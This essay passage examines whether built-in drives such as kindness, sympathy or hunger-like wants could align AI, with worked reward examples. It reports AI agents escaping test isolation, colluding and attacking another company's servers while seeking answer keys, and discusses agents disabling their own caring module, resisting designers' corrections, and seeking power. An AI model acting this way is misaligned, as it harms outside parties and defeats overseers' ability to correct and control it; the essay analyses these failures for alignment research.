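One way to avoid competing bodily needs is to reward an AI directly for kindness, as Joshua Hewson proposed in 2024 in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*. The system would use theory of mind to work out what other people find rewarding, and its own motivation would include helping them get it. Hewson contrasts this with training on human ratings, which shapes a model's behavior without necessarily giving it a motive to be good to people.

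Byrnes agrees that kindness has to be an end in itself. The ambiguity that Villin and Dimitrakakis found in altruistic agents' behaviour would also make the inference in Hewson's approach difficult. Someone also has to decide whose rewards count, and how much, when two people want incompatible things.

### A few wants in charge of a large mind

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador begins *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Before running code there, one agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." When another agent urged it on, it dropped the objection and went back to work.

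Zador concludes that the agents knew the attack was wrong but did not care. He defines both words functionally: a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. This distinction closely resembles the one between cognitive and affective empathy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had instead told Egan that the agents did not know they were cheating. The written objection from the agent Zador quotes is good evidence against Goertzel's view of that agent.

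However, Zador's definition of caring is too loose. It would include a burglar who waits until dark, because the fact that burglary is wrong changes what he does. It would also include an AI that hides a harmful action because it knows people would object. To care, an agent has to treat such a fact as a reason against the action and give it enough weight.

Zador bases his remedy on biology, where he sees a small set of wants keeping lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. He thinks the final round of training current language models to be helpful and harmless is only a veneer. Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems fits this picture, since he estimates in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain. According to Asterisk, some of the most useful ideas for aligning AI are likely to come from studying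 how the steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem.

The deep brain regions that supply innate drives are small but complex. Byrnes thinks people have dozens of these drives, and the regions contain a great variety of cell types. A designer who copied only a few drives might leave out the ones that make people decent. Innate drives also don't fully control behavior. For example, hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and people use contraception.

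A more basic problem is that the Hugging Face attack may itself be an example of a narrow want controlling a large mind. Nautilus' *Can AI "Feel" Pain?* reports that the agents had failed repeatedly at near-impossible tasks and wanted the answer keys. If so, they kept trying to pass the test even though at least one of them had stated an objection. It is good for a few wants to keep control only if they are the right ones, so Zador's proposal leaves the designer with the same problem as LeCun's.

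### How a working sympathy drive can fail

Even if a designer manages to build a machine that feels something like displeasure when people suffer, that reward could still go wrong. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes how this kind of reward goes wrong in people.

An agent that shares another's distress can end it by looking away instead of helping. In a hypothetical example of this choice, the agent's own needs are satisfied, w = 0.5 and β = 100. A partner the agent has stopped noticing adds nothing to its drive.

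| Partner's energy | Reward for ceasing to notice | Reward for one feeding |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 50 | 9.5 |

With the partner at −0.5, looking away earns 12.5 at once. Five feedings would earn the same total (4.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5), but more slowly. If each delivery takes ten steps and γ = 0.99, their discounted value at the start is about 10.1, before counting the effort. An agent able to keep looking away may therefore prefer that to feeding its partner.

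If an agent that has turned away looks back and finds its partner still at −0.5, it loses the 12.5 points it gained by turning away. If the partner has fallen to −0.8, the agent loses 32 points. The agent therefore has more reason never to check as the partner gets worse.

The table also shows that as suffering gets worse, the reward for looking away grows relative to the reward for a single act of help. Byrnes makes the same point with the example of someone bothered by litter in a park, who may pick up one piece but will go to another part of the park if faced with a dumpster's worth. Turning up an AI's sympathy could therefore make it less helpful in the worst cases. Animals can also avoid others' suffering instead of helping, as did the mice that lacked a vasopressin receptor and avoided a companion in pain.

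The simplest way to avoid the discomfort of seeing someone suffer is to look away. A person can also stop seeing the sufferer as a person, decide that they don't matter much, or find reasons to believe that they are fine. Thinking in these ways brings relief, so people have an incentive to do it. Byrnes thinks this happens often, and finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all.

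*Favouring friends.* In Byrnes's theory, people feel more sympathy for those who seem important to them. An agent's coupling weight could also vary from person to person. Suppose it is 0.5 for the agent's owner and 0.1 for a stranger. The owner is slightly hungry, at −0.2, and the stranger is hungrier, at −0.5. Feeding the owner earns the agent 1.5 and feeding the stranger earns it 0.9, so the agent feeds the person who needs the food less. A company selling a personal assistant might even want it to favour its owner in this way.

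*Spite.* Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting would correspond to a negative weight for enemies. With a weight of −0.5, an agent would earn 4.5 points for taking food from an enemy and pushing them from −0.4 to −0.5, the same as it would for feeding a friend at −0.5. Being better at reading distress would help such an agent cause it more effectively.

An obvious precaution is to keep the weight from ever going below zero. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea, and expects that an AI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that an agent that understands others by briefly simulating their feelings may not understand spite if it has none. He suggests that it might need a very small amount of spite, or some only during training.

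*Manipulation by displayed emotion.* Anyone who can make a caring agent believe they are suffering can influence what it does. In a simple simulation, for example, Zhao and colleagues' rescuer answered dozens of false alarms. Byrnes adds that people then have a reason to feel or perform emotions strategically. Users who learned that distress got faster service from an AI would have an incentive to become distressed. Hinton's proposal is especially vulnerable, since a baby controls its mother by displaying need.

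*Making people feel better against their wishes.* A reward for another's pleasure doesn't depend on how the pleasure came about. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to stop a struggle that the friend finds meaningful. His historical examples include lobotomies. Sympathy can also favour relief now over a better life later, or one visible person over others who are made worse off by the help. A machine would have more opportunities than a friend does, because it could reach many people and might find easier ways to change how they feel.

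Rewarding an agent for satisfying people's preferences instead of improving their feelings would avoid some of these cases. But the agent could then earn reward by giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy.

### Remedies, and their own weaknesses

Byrnes offers several reasons why people help even though they could look away. One is what he calls the approval stream. People enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate, which makes it easier to face a friend's suffering. Approval also discourages forcing happiness on others, for example by drugging their drinks, since most people would be appalled to discover it. Byrnes thinks approval usually outweighs the desire to make others happy when the two conflict.

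However, a machine that wanted approval would have familiar faults, such as feigned ignorance, sugar-coating and sycophancy, which Byrnes traces to the same drive. He also notes that people seek the approval of those they look up to. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and find 40-year-olds embarrassing. An AI much more capable than people might look up to other AIs instead. The drive can deter someone from breaking a rule in secret, but Byrnes is confident of this only in the short term.

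Another reason is that anxiety involuntarily pulls people's thoughts back to a problem they would rather forget, which partly counteracts the temptation to look away. A designer could imitate this by calculating the drive from what the agent believes about the partner, whether or not the partner is in view. Suppose the agent assumes that an unseen partner loses 0.003 energy per step. If it turns away from a partner whose energy is −0.5, after 100 steps it will estimate the partner's energy at −0.8 and will have lost 19.5 points. This gives it a reason to go back, or at least to find out whether someone else has brought food.

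This removes the reward for closing its eyes but rewards wishful thinking, since the agent would feel better if it persuaded itself that somebody had. Training beliefs without reward, as Byrnes thinks the brain partly does, would reduce the risk, but the agent could still choose which evidence to look at.

The agent might also change the drive itself. LeCun proposes making the module impossible to alter. This would require security that the agent could not break, and by August 2026 three leading companies had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other systems. Even if the agent could not alter its own module, it could still build a successor that lacks the module.

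Hinton hopes instead that the agent will not want to remove its concern for people. He told the 2025 conference that most caring AI mothers would keep the maternal instinct because they "don't want us to die". This argument holds if the agent judges plans by what would happen to people, because it would expect more of them to suffer if it deleted its concern, and so would refuse. But if the agent judges plans by how much discomfort it will feel afterwards, deletion is the best plan available, since it ends the discomfort permanently. A designer who wants Hinton's result therefore has to make the agent apply its present drive to predicted events in the world, and avoid rewarding it for feeling less discomfort.

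An agent that protects its caring drive from its own editing has the same reason to protect it from its designers. If they discover that they gave the agent the wrong weight for strangers, or a poor idea of what pain looks like, it may resist the correction for the sake of the people it cares about. LeCun's guardrail of submission to humans is meant for such cases, but the system's safety then depends more on that guardrail and less on empathy.

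### Would drives that can be satisfied be safer?

One attraction of hunger as a model for AI drives is that a meal ends it, which limits how much an agent can gain. An agent with one need, at −0.5, can earn at most 25 points of relief, however much food it controls. A risky plan to seize the world's food supply would therefore gain it little more than an ordinary meal would.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies similar reasoning to wants that an AI has picked up by accident. Developers could satisfy such wants when they can do so easily, which would give the AI less reason to misbehave to get what it wants. This might notably reduce reward hacking. But a satisfied AI might also try less hard, and with its modest wants met, it might act mainly on more ambitious ones. According to the essay, a little training could fix the first problem, but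 satiation is unlikely to be enough once such AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

An example with a single need may help explain why. Suppose an agent at its set point believes there is a 1% chance that people will let its level fall to −1, which would lose it 100 points. Removing that risk is worth 1 point, the same as a snack when its level is −0.1. Trying to take over the power supply for that 1 point is plainly not worth the danger for a weak agent, but it may be for an agent powerful enough to do it safely and easily. Satiable drives therefore make an agent less willing to gamble, but it still has an interest in security that it can get with little risk or effort. One precaution is to leave out bodily needs, since a robot can want to recharge simply because its work requires it.

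Satiable drives also fail to rule out strange behaviour on a smaller scale, as Metoyer's key-dropping agents showed.

A caring drive is also hard to satiate, because other people's needs do not run out. Suppose an agent adds up the needs of a million people, each with a weight of 0.5 and each only slightly hungry, at −0.1. It then has 50,000 points of relief to pursue, and as soon as it has fed some people, others are hungry again. A drive that is modest towards one person therefore becomes practically insatiable when it covers everyone. The designer could average the needs instead, but then feeding one starving person among a million would add almost nothing to the agent's reward. The designer could also cap the total, but then the agent would stop caring about any further suffering once it reached the cap.
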